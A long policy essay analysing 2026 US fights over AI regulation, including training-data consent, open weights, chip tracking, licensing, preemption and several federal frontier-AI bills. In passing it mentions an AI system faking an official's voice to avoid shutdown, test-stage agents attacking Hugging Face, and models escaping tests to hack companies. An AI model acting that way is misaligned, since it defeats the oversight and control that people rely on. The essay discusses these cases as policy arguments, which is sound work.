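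The money was for pirated copies, not for training. The court had accepted Anthropic's practice, begun in 2024, of buying millions of printed books, often second-hand, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. Under that ruling, a developer can train on a novel for the price of a used paperback, and the author gets nothing from the sale.

GPT-4 was reportedly trained on about 10 trillion words, as much text as 100 million books of 100,000 words each. At $3,000 a book, that would cost $300 billion. At $10, the price of a used paperback, it would cost $1 billion, less than Anthropic's settlement. Neither figure is a forecast, because most training text comes from web pages, not books. Still, a consent rule would probably slow the leading companies only if the price were very high or many owners refused to sell.

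Requiring consent for training data would mostly affect abilities that have little to do with catastrophe. A model becomes good at hacking by training on code and practising on tasks that a computer can score. Novels and film scripts contribute little to this. If every Hollywood screenwriter refused consent, the next model might write worse dialogue but still be just as good at breaking into a hospital's computers.

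EFF's warning that private licences "will entrench the best-funded and earliest-arriving companies" is more convincing. Having fewer companies could help prevent catastrophe, because inspectors can watch five more easily than five hundred. But those five would have more power, and fewer outsiders would understand the technology well enough to check them.

Some proposals would reduce this advantage. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, argues that developers cannot negotiate with millions of creators. It suggests data trusts, which would charge every developer a standard fee and divide the money among authors. A small company could then get the same licence as Google, though it would still need enough money to pay the fee.

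Individual bargaining may not bring creators much. *Market Design for AI* (2026) argues that a market in licences would fail even if negotiating cost nothing, because AI firms have market power and creators' works overlap. If a developer has already licensed 900 detective novels, the author of the next one has little to bargain with. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) gives another reason for doubt in its title. This could happen if payment encouraged people to supply better material to a system that competes with them.

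Lawfare published the opposite view, that copyright lawsuits are an "existential threat" to American AI companies and endanger their lead over China. Anthropic survived the largest known copyright settlement, so this view looks exaggerated, at least for companies of its size. Consent rules probably do little to help or hinder the prevention of catastrophe, so legislators can decide on them based on fairness.

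### Replicas, labels and the right to appeal

Rules on digital replicas, which actors want most, are modestly relevant to preventing catastrophe. A criminal, or an AI system trying to avoid being shut down, could fake a health minister's voice during an epidemic. A law like the NO FAKES Act would let the minister have the recording taken down, but people might already have acted on it by then. The law would also restrict some lawful parody.

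Labels could work faster. AB 2713, a California bill awaiting a vote in the state senate in June 2026, would bar large platforms from knowingly removing provenance data, a record attached to a file that shows where it came from. Attackers will not label their fakes, but if genuine government broadcasts always carried a signature that phones could check, people would have reason to distrust any broadcast without one.

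The impact assessments and appeals that civil liberties groups want would help most against gradual dependence on AI. Suppose a benefits office lets software decide every claim for ten years and dismisses its caseworkers. If the software then starts making strange decisions, nobody is left who knows how to do the job. A right to appeal to a person would force the office to keep some caseworkers who know how to decide claims and have the authority to overrule the software.

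These rules would do little to stop a biological weapon or an escaped model, since nobody would discover either in a benefits office. The rules also take up staff time, and an assessment is useless if nobody reads it. But the information could help American legislators. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from 18 state committees on AI and found that they emphasised benefits over risks, and that their discussions of risks tended to be brief and vague.

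### Open-weight models

Investors in start-ups, Meta and EFF all defend the freedom to publish a model's weights. Safety researchers worry about publication because nobody can take the weights back. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, so someone with a copy can train it again until it stops refusing. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that users can often remove the safeguards easily. He also cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the best open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

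With a gap that short, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, restricting closed models gains little time. An American ban on publishing weights would do little to change this at present, because most of the capable open models are Chinese. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls still work at certain chokepoints, but not on weights that a developer has already published. Access to advanced chips is one obvious candidate. Hedlin would rather the United States develop safer open models, so that the rest of the world doesn't rely on China's.

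In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open models by US companies. When people accused Anthropic of wanting such bans to protect its business, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for one. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries more that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful model, which would be just as dangerous if the government kept the weights private. A ban on use by US companies would also not stop terrorists from using Chinese models.

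Open models also help safety research. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which opposed an early version of the bill, called them essential to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A researcher who has the weights can trace how the model reaches an answer, which a chat window doesn't allow. But much of this work can use models well behind the most advanced ones. Publishing a dangerous model therefore hinders the prevention of catastrophe a great deal, while the benefit of publishing a harmless one is small, so the sensible rule is to test models for dangerous abilities before publishing them.

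### An open-weight model trained on licensed data

Imagine a small company that wants to build a model without taking anybody's work. It pays for 200,000 books, a newspaper's archive, a large library of computer code and thirty years of biology journals. Every owner signs a contract that allows training. The company then publishes the weights so that anyone can use the model for free.

A novelist who cares about consent has little to complain about, since she agreed and got paid. AB 412 would have exempted the company, because it covered only models trained on some unlicensed copyrighted material. EFF would probably like the free model but point out that most programmers could never have afforded the contracts.

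A safety researcher would ask what the model can do. The journals include papers on how viruses spread, and their publishers' consent does not make that knowledge safer. If the model is good at explaining why an experiment on a virus failed, a terrorist can download it, remove its refusals and use it on a computer that nobody monitors.

A second company might train its model on pirated books but keep the weights on its own servers, let outside testers examine the model for months, and close the accounts of customers who ask about weapons. The safety researcher would be fairly content with this company, but the novelist would want to sue it. Whether a developer had permission to use its data is a separate question from whether its model is dangerous, and a law that addresses one will not resolve the other.

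The novelist may not be happy with the open model either. If her contract allowed training for five years, she cannot recall the copies of the model that people have downloaded when it ends. A stranger could also retrain the model on her books alone until it imitates her, and the company that paid her could not stop this. Unions that negotiate training licences therefore have their own reason to ask whether the developer plans to publish the weights.

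### Liability and whistleblowers

Safety groups and many critics of large technology companies want developers to pay for the harm their models cause. Liability gives a company a reason to take care even where no inspector knows what to look for. The R Street letter objects that liability is incompatible with open-source software, whose authors cannot control what strangers do with it. That is a good reason to hold only careless developers liable, but it is a weaker argument for exempting a company that never tested its model.

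Liability works best when a company can afford to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and its model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to that amount. But the company can lose only what it has, so its shareholders' expected loss is only $50 million, and they would sensibly refuse to spend $100 million on the precaution. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though no insurer could cover the largest disasters.

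Whistleblower protection costs far less and helps against any danger that a company's staff can see but outsiders cannot. In their September letter to the Senate, the CAIS Action Fund and its allies cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer. They presented whistleblower protection as worth Congress's attention but did not make it one of their minimum conditions, according to ARI's copy of the letter. They arguably should have, because auditors need insiders to tell them where to look.

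*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, one of whom said they had lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that was the reason, which is an argument for an official body that could hear both sides. Such a body would get some false alarms, but staff who went to a newspaper instead might reveal security secrets.

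### Tracking chips and watching people

Safety groups want governments to monitor computers more closely, which conflicts less than it seems to with civil liberties groups' demand for less surveillance of people. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a government can count the chips in a warehouse without collecting information about the public.

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but at present it cannot count the chips very well. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, quotes one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them to China in 2024 and 2025, enough computing power for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

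The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check where exported chips are. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be less than 300 kilometres away. A chip moved from Singapore to Shanghai could not reply that quickly to a server in Singapore.

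The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

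The bill may also be too weak, because it would let officials choose "periodic" inspections instead of location signals. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants surprise visits like those at nuclear sites.

Checks on customers are more intrusive. A cloud company that rents out chips would have to identify its largest customers, as banks do, and perhaps tell the government who they are. This could expose a terrorist group or a sanctioned state training a model in secret. EFF opposed similar record-keeping in SB 1047.

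How much privacy people lose depends on how many chips a customer can rent before the rule applies. A threshold of ten thousand chips would affect only a few hundred companies. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, and the threshold will have to fall for the rule to keep working. MIRI's draft treaty starts at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which many university departments could buy. Recording what customers compute would also intrude much more on privacy than recording who they are, because the records could include an unpublished novel or a dissident's files.

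Limits on face recognition and similar surveillance make it harder for a government to use AI to stay in power, so safety researchers who worry about permanent dictatorship have good reason to support them. These limits still allow checks on chips and large cloud accounts.

### Licensing and the power of the state

Many safety researchers want developers to need permission before releasing their most capable models. In 2026 the United States came close to such a system without passing a law. President Trump's June order asked companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for a 30-day review. Officials then asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI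 complied but said this should not become normal, because it kept useful tools from people who defend computer networks.

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models, a choice the companies had previously made. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also includes a White House official's denial that the administration approves releases. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, found it unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was really voluntary.

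CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finished its framework for these reviews in August but still had not published it in September. Large AI companies had read it, but most open-source developers had not, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Groups from the left and the right asked the government to release it. By mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists these among other gaps and calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing.

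This improvised system slowed the spread of models that were unusually good at hacking, which may have done some good. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House also created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, and that the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Safety groups had been asking Congress for compulsory audits without success.

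But officials who can delay a model for good reasons can also misuse that power. Suppose an administration dislikes how a new chatbot answers questions about a recent election. It could delay the model and cite cybersecurity. The company might lose billions of dollars while it waited, so next time it would train the model to give answers the administration would like before submitting it. Hundreds of millions of people would then get slightly different answers, though no official had banned anything. None of these reports shows that the government has done this, but secret criteria would make it very hard to detect.

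Officials who control access to the most capable models can reserve them for the army, the intelligence agencies and friendly companies. That would keep the models away from terrorists but make it easier for a government to entrench itself.

The best protection is to state in law what the licence is for. The law could list the dangers that justify a refusal, such as help with biological weapons, and bar officials from refusing a licence because of a model's opinions. Officials would have to publish their tests as far as security allowed, decide by a deadline and give reasons that the developer could challenge in court. A judge could read the most sensitive evidence in private. Civil liberties groups want much the same protections for people who lose a welfare benefit, and these protections would suit an AI company equally well.

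Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A licensing law like this could leave the government with less arbitrary power than it has now, depending on how tightly it limits the officials who give approval.

A licence for release would also miss some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that were being tested, so a useful law would have to cover how developers use models internally. An American licence wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. Licensing would still help, because a few American companies build the most capable models and officials could stop a dangerous release before anyone got hurt.

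### A ban on superintelligence

A ban would do more than any other demand to prevent a loss of control, if countries obeyed it. It would also have greater drawbacks, because discoveries would be lost and governments would need far-reaching powers to enforce it.

A ban depends on the same tracking of chips that the industry association calls infeasible. If the chips smuggled to China were each about as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for about 28,000 clusters of 16 chips, the limit in MIRI's treaty. Inspectors would first have to find them, so people who want a ban should care about the details of the Chip Security Act.

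A ban in one country alone could backfire. If the United States stopped and China did not, the first superintelligence would belong to an authoritarian government, which is Amodei's main fear. Because American companies are ahead, a ban in the United States would still delay superintelligence somewhat, and the delay would be valuable if it led to a treaty.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators did not expect his proposal or two rival AI bills to move. Public worry alone may not change that. A Quinnipiac poll in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but people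 who want guardrails do not necessarily want a pause or a ban.

### The demands compared

The last column concerns only the risk of catastrophe. A demand that does little about it may still be worth meeting.

| Demand | Who mainly wants it | What it could prevent | Main cost | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and payment for training data | Creative unions | Very little, unless prices are extremely high | Small developers drop out | Neither helps nor hinders much |
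| Disclosure of training data | Creative unions, academic critics | Very little, though auditors could use the records | Time spent searching | Neither, or helps slightly |
| Replica and labelling rules | Actors | Faked messages in an emergency | Removal of lawful parody | Helps slightly |
| Impact assessments and appeals | Civil liberties groups | Dependence on systems nobody can overrule | Staff time | Helps slightly |
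| Limits on surveillance | Civil liberties groups | A government using AI to stay in power | Police lose some leads | Helps |
| Chip tracking and customer checks | Safety groups | Secret training by criminals or hostile states | Some loss of privacy, more if thresholds fall | Helps |
| Freedom to publish weights | Start-up investors, Meta, EFF | Control of AI by a few companies | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Hinders if the model is dangerous; otherwise helps slightly |
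| Developer liability | Safety groups, critics of large technology companies | Careless development | Caution about useful products | Helps, but least with the largest disasters |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety groups, AI company staff | Dangers that a company hides | False alarms and leaks | Helps |
| Licensing before release | Many safety researchers | Release of a model with dangerous abilities | Delay, and power for officials | Helps if the law limits officials' discretion |
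| Ban on superintelligence | MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, Sanders | Loss of control to a superintelligence | Lost benefits and intrusive enforcement | Helps most if countries can verify it; could hinder if one country acts alone |

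## The fight over state laws and the alliances of 2025 and 2026

State legislatures passed SB 53, the RAISE Act, the replica laws that actors wanted and some of the rules on biased software that civil rights groups wanted. Since 2025, Congress has repeatedly considered a federal law that would displace state AI laws. Groups that otherwise have little in common oppose it together because each would lose state laws it wanted.

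### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 supporters of preemption tried to use President Trump's budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced every state law aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Seventeen Republican governors had also opposed it, according to the ACLU.

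The vote understates how much support the idea had. Senators often join the winning side once they know the result, and within months supporters were trying to put a similar clause into the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders dropped the clause that December after state legislators, attorneys general and members of the public objected.

Trump then issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president cannot repeal a state's law by order. Opponents threatened to sue over the order, Route Fifty reported. Only Congress could give the industry the single set of national rules it wanted.

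### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had convinced her to act. In early June 2026 they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered subjects from school lessons about AI to the disclosure of mass layoffs.

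Its main provisions on catastrophic risk applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and let independent organisations audit them. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would license the auditors and write detailed rules for them, with $100 million a year for its work.

In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and regulate "post-deployment activities".

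This resembles the division between regulating a model and regulating its uses, but many laws do both. For example, a state might forbid companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law would apply to a product already on the market, but the only reliable way to comply may be to train the model differently. A court would then have to decide whether the state had regulated the chatbot's development.

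Bullock, who works on frontier AI at the Institute for Law & AI, expects courts to look at a law's practical effect. He cites a case in which federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of certain pork instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, a state could not save a rule about AI training by calling it a rule about sales.

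On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden California's law on disclosing training data, parts of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material, and Colorado's law on automated decisions. Idaho's chatbot law for children might or might not have survived.

### Why different groups objected

The ACLU objected the day the draft appeared. Jina John, one of its lawyers, argued that states had been protecting people from AI in hiring, lending and health care while Congress mostly had not, and warned against giving technology companies "a blank check to deploy these technologies". The objection fits the ACLU's picture of AI as something institutions use on people. But the draft did leave states some power over deployment, so the objection holds only if courts read "development" broadly.

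At a press conference hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the safety groups, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference criticized the draft. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," she said, according to Route Fifty. Audits for catastrophic risk would not help someone whom faulty software had shut out of a job or a home. Another speaker, the law professor Zephyr Teachout, argued that people should be able to govern themselves as technology changes, which is a reason to oppose preemption however one pictures AI.

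More than 200 state legislators from 42 states and both parties also wrote to Congress. They warned that the clause could override laws on privacy, on discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse images. These laws address concerns of privacy campaigners, civil rights lawyers, artists and parents.

The broadest opposition came in a letter from more than 130 organisations, reproduced in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. The signatories included the Writers Guild of America West, the National Association of Voice Actors, the digital rights group Access Now, the Service Employees International Union, several groups against human trafficking, and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. They saw value in federal audits and transparency rules but did not want to accept a ban on state laws in exchange for them.

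Their main argument was that states cannot regulate what AI does without affecting how companies build it. If a state bans chatbots from helping people make biological weapons, developers have to train their chatbots to refuse. They also expected companies to make this argument in court against almost any state AI law. An attorney general with a small budget might then drop a case that the state would have won.

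Some of their examples are stronger than others. A lender that refuses people because of their race already breaks general discrimination law, which the draft exempted. California's law on replicas of dead performers requires producers to get consent, which they can do without anyone retraining a model. But the worry about expensive lawsuits is reasonable even for those laws, because nobody knew how courts would read the phrase "specifically regulating", which no earlier preemption law had used.

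Safety groups liked more of the draft. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and pointed to state laws that did more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection.

Industry groups also opposed the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A company that wanted permanent preemption and no audits could find as much to dislike in it as the ACLU did. Shared opposition is therefore poor evidence of an alliance, and some of these groups would have wanted opposite amendments.

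### The case for fixing the draft

Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal plan for frontier AI so far but would do more harm than good as written, and he wanted Congress to fix it.

His case for a federal law rests mostly on capacity. Under Illinois's audit rule, developers choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The state's law requires auditors to follow accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to write them. Under the federal draft, CAISI could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke a bad auditor's licence.

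The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety plans. California's law has no realistic way to do this, and Bullock complains that xAI complies by publishing a cursory, general plan. A federal agency would need years to hire experts and learn to regulate AI well, which is a reason to start before an emergency.

He wanted three main repairs:

- Preemption should cover only state laws on catastrophic risk that the federal rules would actually replace.
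- Employees should have protection when they report a serious danger, even if their employer has broken no law.
- CAISI should have clear power to act when an auditor finds a developer's precautions inadequate.

Bullock expected the narrower preemption alone to lead most safety advocates, and others such as child safety groups, to support the bill or stop opposing it. His larger worry about the original clause was that it would block laws states had not yet written. A three-year ban would have covered 2027 to 2029, when legislators might respond to more capable models by passing rules that were politically impossible in 2026.

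He was nearly as critical of people who wanted to reject the draft and wait. He argued that without a law, officials would keep improvising, as they had that June when they used export controls against Anthropic's Fable model. The 130 groups that signed the letter could correctly answer that Congress was free to pass the audits alone. But Obernolte had agreed to the audits as part of a bargain, and a bill without preemption might have lost his support.

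### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Groups could oppose preemption together without agreeing on what they wanted instead. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, had already tried to get a similar range of people to agree on shared aims. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) describes how faith groups, unions, conservatives and progressives wrote a declaration over several workshops and gathered in New Orleans to ratify it. The institute published the declaration on 4 March 2026.

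The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. Its preamble calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that strengthen human abilities. The principles repeat the institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence and would also forbid systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist being shut down.

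The preamble uses "tools" to describe what AI should be. Calling AI a tool is therefore consistent with asking for an off switch that it cannot resist, even though an ordinary tool would not resist one. People who believe AI is already only a tool can support the preamble, and so can people who fear AI will soon be an agent and want the law to prevent that. The ban on superintelligence is then a way of keeping AI a tool. Marc Andreessen also calls AI a tool, but he argues that such rules are unnecessary because he thinks AI cannot be anything else.

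The wording also makes the document easy to sign. Only the institute put its name to the preamble, while the other signatories agreed with the "spirit" of the principles. Under one principle, AI must not serve as a "liability shield" for the people who deploy it, which addresses the worry that calling AI an agent excuses its makers. Another opposes legal personhood for AI and the design of systems that would deserve it. Opposing such designs makes sense only to someone who thinks these systems might be possible.

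The declaration leaves out some of the groups' most important demands. It gives people rights over their personal data, including data in training sets, but does not call for developers to pay for creative work. It defends privacy and free speech without mentioning discrimination or police face recognition. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, signed anyway. The text does call for labels on AI-generated content, and its preamble objects to replacing human creators.

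A poll of 1,004 likely voters accompanied the declaration. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80 per cent preferred a statement combining human control, privacy, protection for children and accountable companies to one favouring fast progress and few rules. Hardly anyone opposes protecting children, so the result is weak evidence of which other parts people would keep if they had to choose. On a separate question, 69 per cent agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until it was safe and had public support, and 9 per cent disagreed.

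### Who signed

A much smaller alliance of 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, asking for binding standards, compulsory audits and freedom for states to go further. Half of them had also endorsed the declaration, either directly or through a sister organisation. These included Public Citizen, Common Cause, Encode and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media signed only the letter.

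The unions and civil liberties groups that appear most often in arguments over AI mostly stayed off these lists.

| Organisation | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Letter against the Great American AI Act | September letter to the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | No | No, but issued its own statement | No |
| Leadership Conference | No | No, but spoke against the draft | No |
| EFF | No | No | No |
| Writers Guild of America | No | Western branch only | No |
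| SAG-AFTRA | Yes | No | No |

The declaration column shows the organisations listed in April 2026, and others may have joined since. Individuals also signed, including Jeffrey Bennett, who is the actors' union's general counsel, and Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained.

An organisation's failure to sign a letter is weak evidence that it disagreed. It may not have been asked to sign, or its lawyers may not have had time to read the text. The ACLU clearly shared the September letter's aim of preserving state laws, and SAG-AFTRA had supported SB 1047. EFF's absence is less surprising because it has opposed several rules on developers that safety groups wanted.

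Signing the September letter also meant declaring, according to the copy from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". A writers' union might want audits and state laws without wanting to say that. The declaration's supporters did not have to endorse its reasons, which were in a preamble that only the institute signed. This may help explain why its list of supporters was much longer.

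Seven organisations, again counting sister groups, appear on all three lists: the Alliance for Secure AI, Common Cause, Demand Progress, Design It For Us, the Economic Security Project, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project. Apart from the Alliance, they are mostly known for campaigns about corporate power, democracy or young people's safety online, rather than for a theory of what AI is. Distrust of large technology companies had also united many supporters of SB 1047.

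### Agreement without shared reasons

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of alliance an "incompletely theorized agreement". People can agree to protect an endangered species even if one values nature for its own sake, another worries about the ecosystem, and a third hopes the species will yield a medicine. They would make no progress if they had to settle their philosophical differences first. Similarly, judges often agree on who should win a case but not on a general theory of law.

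Sunstein also described the opposite situation, in which people share a principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, people who all favour racial equality may disagree about affirmative action.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They saw researchers dividing into two camps, one concerned with AI's immediate harms and the other with its long-term dangers. They proposed that the camps cooperate on particular policies both had reason to want, while keeping their different outlooks.

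Opponents of the Great American AI Act largely did not need to agree on whether AI is a copier or an agent. A voice actor and a safety researcher could both tell Congress to reject the preemption clause, one to protect laws about training data and the other to protect future laws about dangerous models. Having several reasons also made the alliance sturdier, since the voice actor would still oppose preemption even if new research showed that AI would never escape human control.

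Obernolte and Trahan's draft was a different kind of agreement, in which each of them accepted something unwelcome to get something else. Such a bargain fails if either side can get what it wants separately.

The alliance against preemption could split if Congress offered some of the groups in it more than others. Under Bullock's narrower clause, state laws on discrimination and training data would survive, and safety groups would get federal audits in place of the state laws they lost. Safety groups might then support the bill while the Leadership Conference still objected that it did nothing for civil rights. Congress could instead spare state safety laws and displace only the rules on training data. The writers' allies might not oppose that bill over copyright alone.

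The declaration is closer to a shared principle than to an agreement on specific cases, so its signatories would probably disagree when somebody tried to turn it into law. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, hinted at this in a note to its endorsement, which said that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration".

The prohibition on superintelligence would need the most elaboration. MIRI's proposed treaty would stop companies from training even models much smaller than GPT-4. An actor who signed because she did not want a machine to replace her might be surprised that the ban also ruled out a better translation program. If Congress set a much higher limit to keep her support, some safety researchers would think the ban useless. To agree on a limit, the signatories would after all have to argue about how dangerous AI is.

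Open-weight models would raise a similar problem. The declaration condemns AI monopolies and calls for people to be able to shut down powerful systems promptly. Publishing a model's weights helps counter monopolies but makes it impossible to promptly shut down copies on other people's computers. The declaration does not say which goal matters more, so a legislature would have to decide.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

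On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model provisions of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. They still wanted uniform national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which had also signed the Pro-Human declaration, welcomed the bill because it relied on competing independent auditors. Capitol Releases quotes him as saying they could keep up with AI better than fixed rules. The Alliance for a Better Future praised the bill for a different reason, saying it protected Americans while preserving the country's lead.

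Trahan later revised it. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December it was one of three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
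| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What developers must meet | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Federal safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
| Republican sponsor | None; talks with Obernolte continue | None | Maloy |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest. It would place evaluators in the company's offices, where they might notice a problem, such as agents getting onto the internet without permission, before it became a break-in. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable and require people to oversee the work, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

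The bill's sponsors gave different reasons for it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs, a California Democrat, spoke of models that break out of tests and hack other companies, and called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, a Utah Republican, wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" and Utah to be free to write its own safeguards. Maloy could present the bill as respecting the states, whereas the federal law Obernolte had offered Republicans restrained them.

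All three bills would preserve state laws, as the safety groups' September letter demanded. The revised FRONTIER Act fails the letter's first condition, because the government would set no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act meets that condition, though the signatories might still want auditors who are independent of both the government and the companies.

Creative unions would gain mainly because the bills leave California's disclosure law and the state replica laws in place. The bills' main provisions do not make anyone pay for training data. Civil rights groups would likewise keep state rules on biased software but get no new federal ones, so the Leadership Conference's complaint about the June draft still applies. EFF's worry that officials could misuse the shutdown powers in SB 1047 applies equally to the power to block a release. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process,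 but the value of that promise will depend on the final wording.

Two other proposals show how widely the possible federal laws still differ. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence comes closest to the Pro-Human declaration's boldest principle. The bill's pause would last until new federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Hashim considers Anthropic's leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thinks it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

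None of these proposals is law, and Congress may not act soon. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, only the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would begin almost immediately, while most of the other rules would start 18 months later. If it passed in June 2027, those rules would start in December 2028, and until then developers would mostly be bound by the state laws that the moratorium's supporters had tried to remove.
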